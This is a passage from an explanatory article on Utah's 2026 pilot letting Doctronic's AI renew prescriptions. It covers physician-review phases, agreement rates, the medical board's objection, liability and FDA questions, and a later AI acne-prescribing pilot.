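With 192 drugs, 250 patients average about 1.3 per drug. A few drugs are very common, so many others would probably have no cases. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.2%. Becker's Hospital Review describes a stricter version, in which doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so doctors could have to check up to 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. The state can amend the protocol in writing, which may explain the difference.

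#### Early claims that no doctor was involved

In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated 21 April. When the pilot started, Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that AI was prescribing medication with "no doctor required", and Becker's Hospital Review wrongly described renewals "without physician involvement". The state had encouraged these descriptions, which were inaccurate at the time, by advertising "autonomous AI". Doctors were still reviewing all the renewals in July, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and the company expected to switch to full automation soon.

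So for at least its first six months, the pilot tested real-time advice. The results from those months show how often doctors agreed with the software, but they can't show how safe it is without a doctor.

#### What the results show

The state released five months of results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. For every 1,000 cases, that gives:

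| AI's decision | Cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The 65 renewals matter most for safety because they would have gone straight to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The physicians wanted more information in these cases, such as laboratory results, but that does not mean that the drugs would have harmed the patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

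A 91% agreement rate may make the software look safer than it is, since the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the software failed to find it, the physician could easily miss it too. The physicians may also have been somewhat too ready to trust the software (automation bias), which a study of agreement alone would not reveal.

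Less impressive figures followed on 22 October 2026, when the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, summarises the data. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that physicians checked, both reviewers disagreed with the AI about safety. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures.

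The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the May results but completed only about a quarter of requests by September, so the pilot had not yet relieved doctors of much work. The two figures may count different things. For example, the 2,317 could include people who failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. A doctor may also have approved some of the renewals described as "completed by the AI". The post doesn't say how many renewals the physicians reviewed, so the 13 safety disagreements can't be converted into an error rate.

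#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a doctor should check that the drug still works, look for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this review, they said, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years. The members supported testing AI in medicine but wanted people with medical backgrounds to review each proposal first.

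State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that physicians were checking every renewal. This answered the immediate safety concern well, but not the concern about Phase 3, when doctors will check only a small sample. The Associated Press reports that the five members of the board overseeing the programme are AI specialists and that none are doctors. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its performance results with the medical board, so it is odd that nobody consulted the medical board before the launch.

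The objection is partly about distrust and partly about missing information. Bihorac cites a 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found nothing in public documents showing that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They point out that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need regular blood tests. Software can ask a patient whether she has had the test, but her answer is weaker evidence than the result.

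In May, Utah considered whether to require access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because doctors often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. But a doctor at the patient's usual clinic can open the patient's record when something seems wrong.

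#### Accountability in the pilot

Utah agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the AI for renewals covered by the agreement. It made a similar promise to clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. As a result, a doctor may be named on a prescription they never saw, and the state will not discipline them for it.

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concern that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, the terms also cap damages and require individual arbitration. Patients might therefore find it hard to use their right to sue. Digital Diagnostics, which accepts liability for its eye screening, has a clearer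 arrangement.

It is also unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so software that does a doctor's job could fall under both or neither. The decision-support exemption requires a professional who can review a recommendation, so a system that decides on renewals by itself does not seem to qualify. Utah's waiver covers only state rules, and its agreement leaves the company responsible for any federal permission. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the FDA declined to comment on the programme in January because it considered the matter outside its responsibilities.

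#### From renewals to new prescriptions

Mello has warned about scope creep, in which permission for a limited use of AI soon leads to much wider use. Utah has already moved beyond renewals. In October 2026 Nolla Health started a pilot in which software examines a patient's face through an app, grades the acne and chooses a treatment. HealthDay reports that the software can prescribe only eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month.

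The state seems to have responded to some of the criticism. Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, will also test AI tools, with oversight from third-party evaluators. Jim Hotaling of University of Utah Health expects the tools to improve care with "a human in the loop", so many of these tests may involve AI giving advice rather than acting autonomously.

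### What the permitted systems have in common

Each of these systems has a much narrower task than a doctor's. The eye-screening software answers one question, Doctronic's software renews treatments that someone else chose, and Nolla's chooses from eight skin products. Insulin controllers adjust one drug to reach one target. A narrow task makes testing easier and limits what the software can do when it is wrong.

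Each system also has a fallback. The screening software refers a patient to a specialist if her images are too poor, and Doctronic's software passes complicated requests to a physician. This works because these patients can usually wait, but a patient on an insulin controller can't, so the controller has dose limits and a background rate instead.

The evidence behind the systems allowed to act varies widely. IDx-DR had to meet targets in a trial before the FDA authorised it, and insulin controllers have been tested in many trials. To support its prescription-renewal system, Doctronic offered a comparison of its chatbot with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases, which is a different task. Utah is collecting most of the relevant evidence during the pilot. This is defensible while doctors approve every renewal, but harder to defend if the state allows full automation before establishing which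 disagreements between the system and doctors were dangerous.

Regulators could decide how much evidence to require by grading systems on both autonomy and clinical significance, as the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 suggests for generative AI. Software that renews a vitamin is as autonomous as software that renews a blood thinner, but an error with the blood thinner could kill. A regulator could then allow vitamin renewals after modest testing and require a trial for blood thinner renewals, even when the same chatbot does both.
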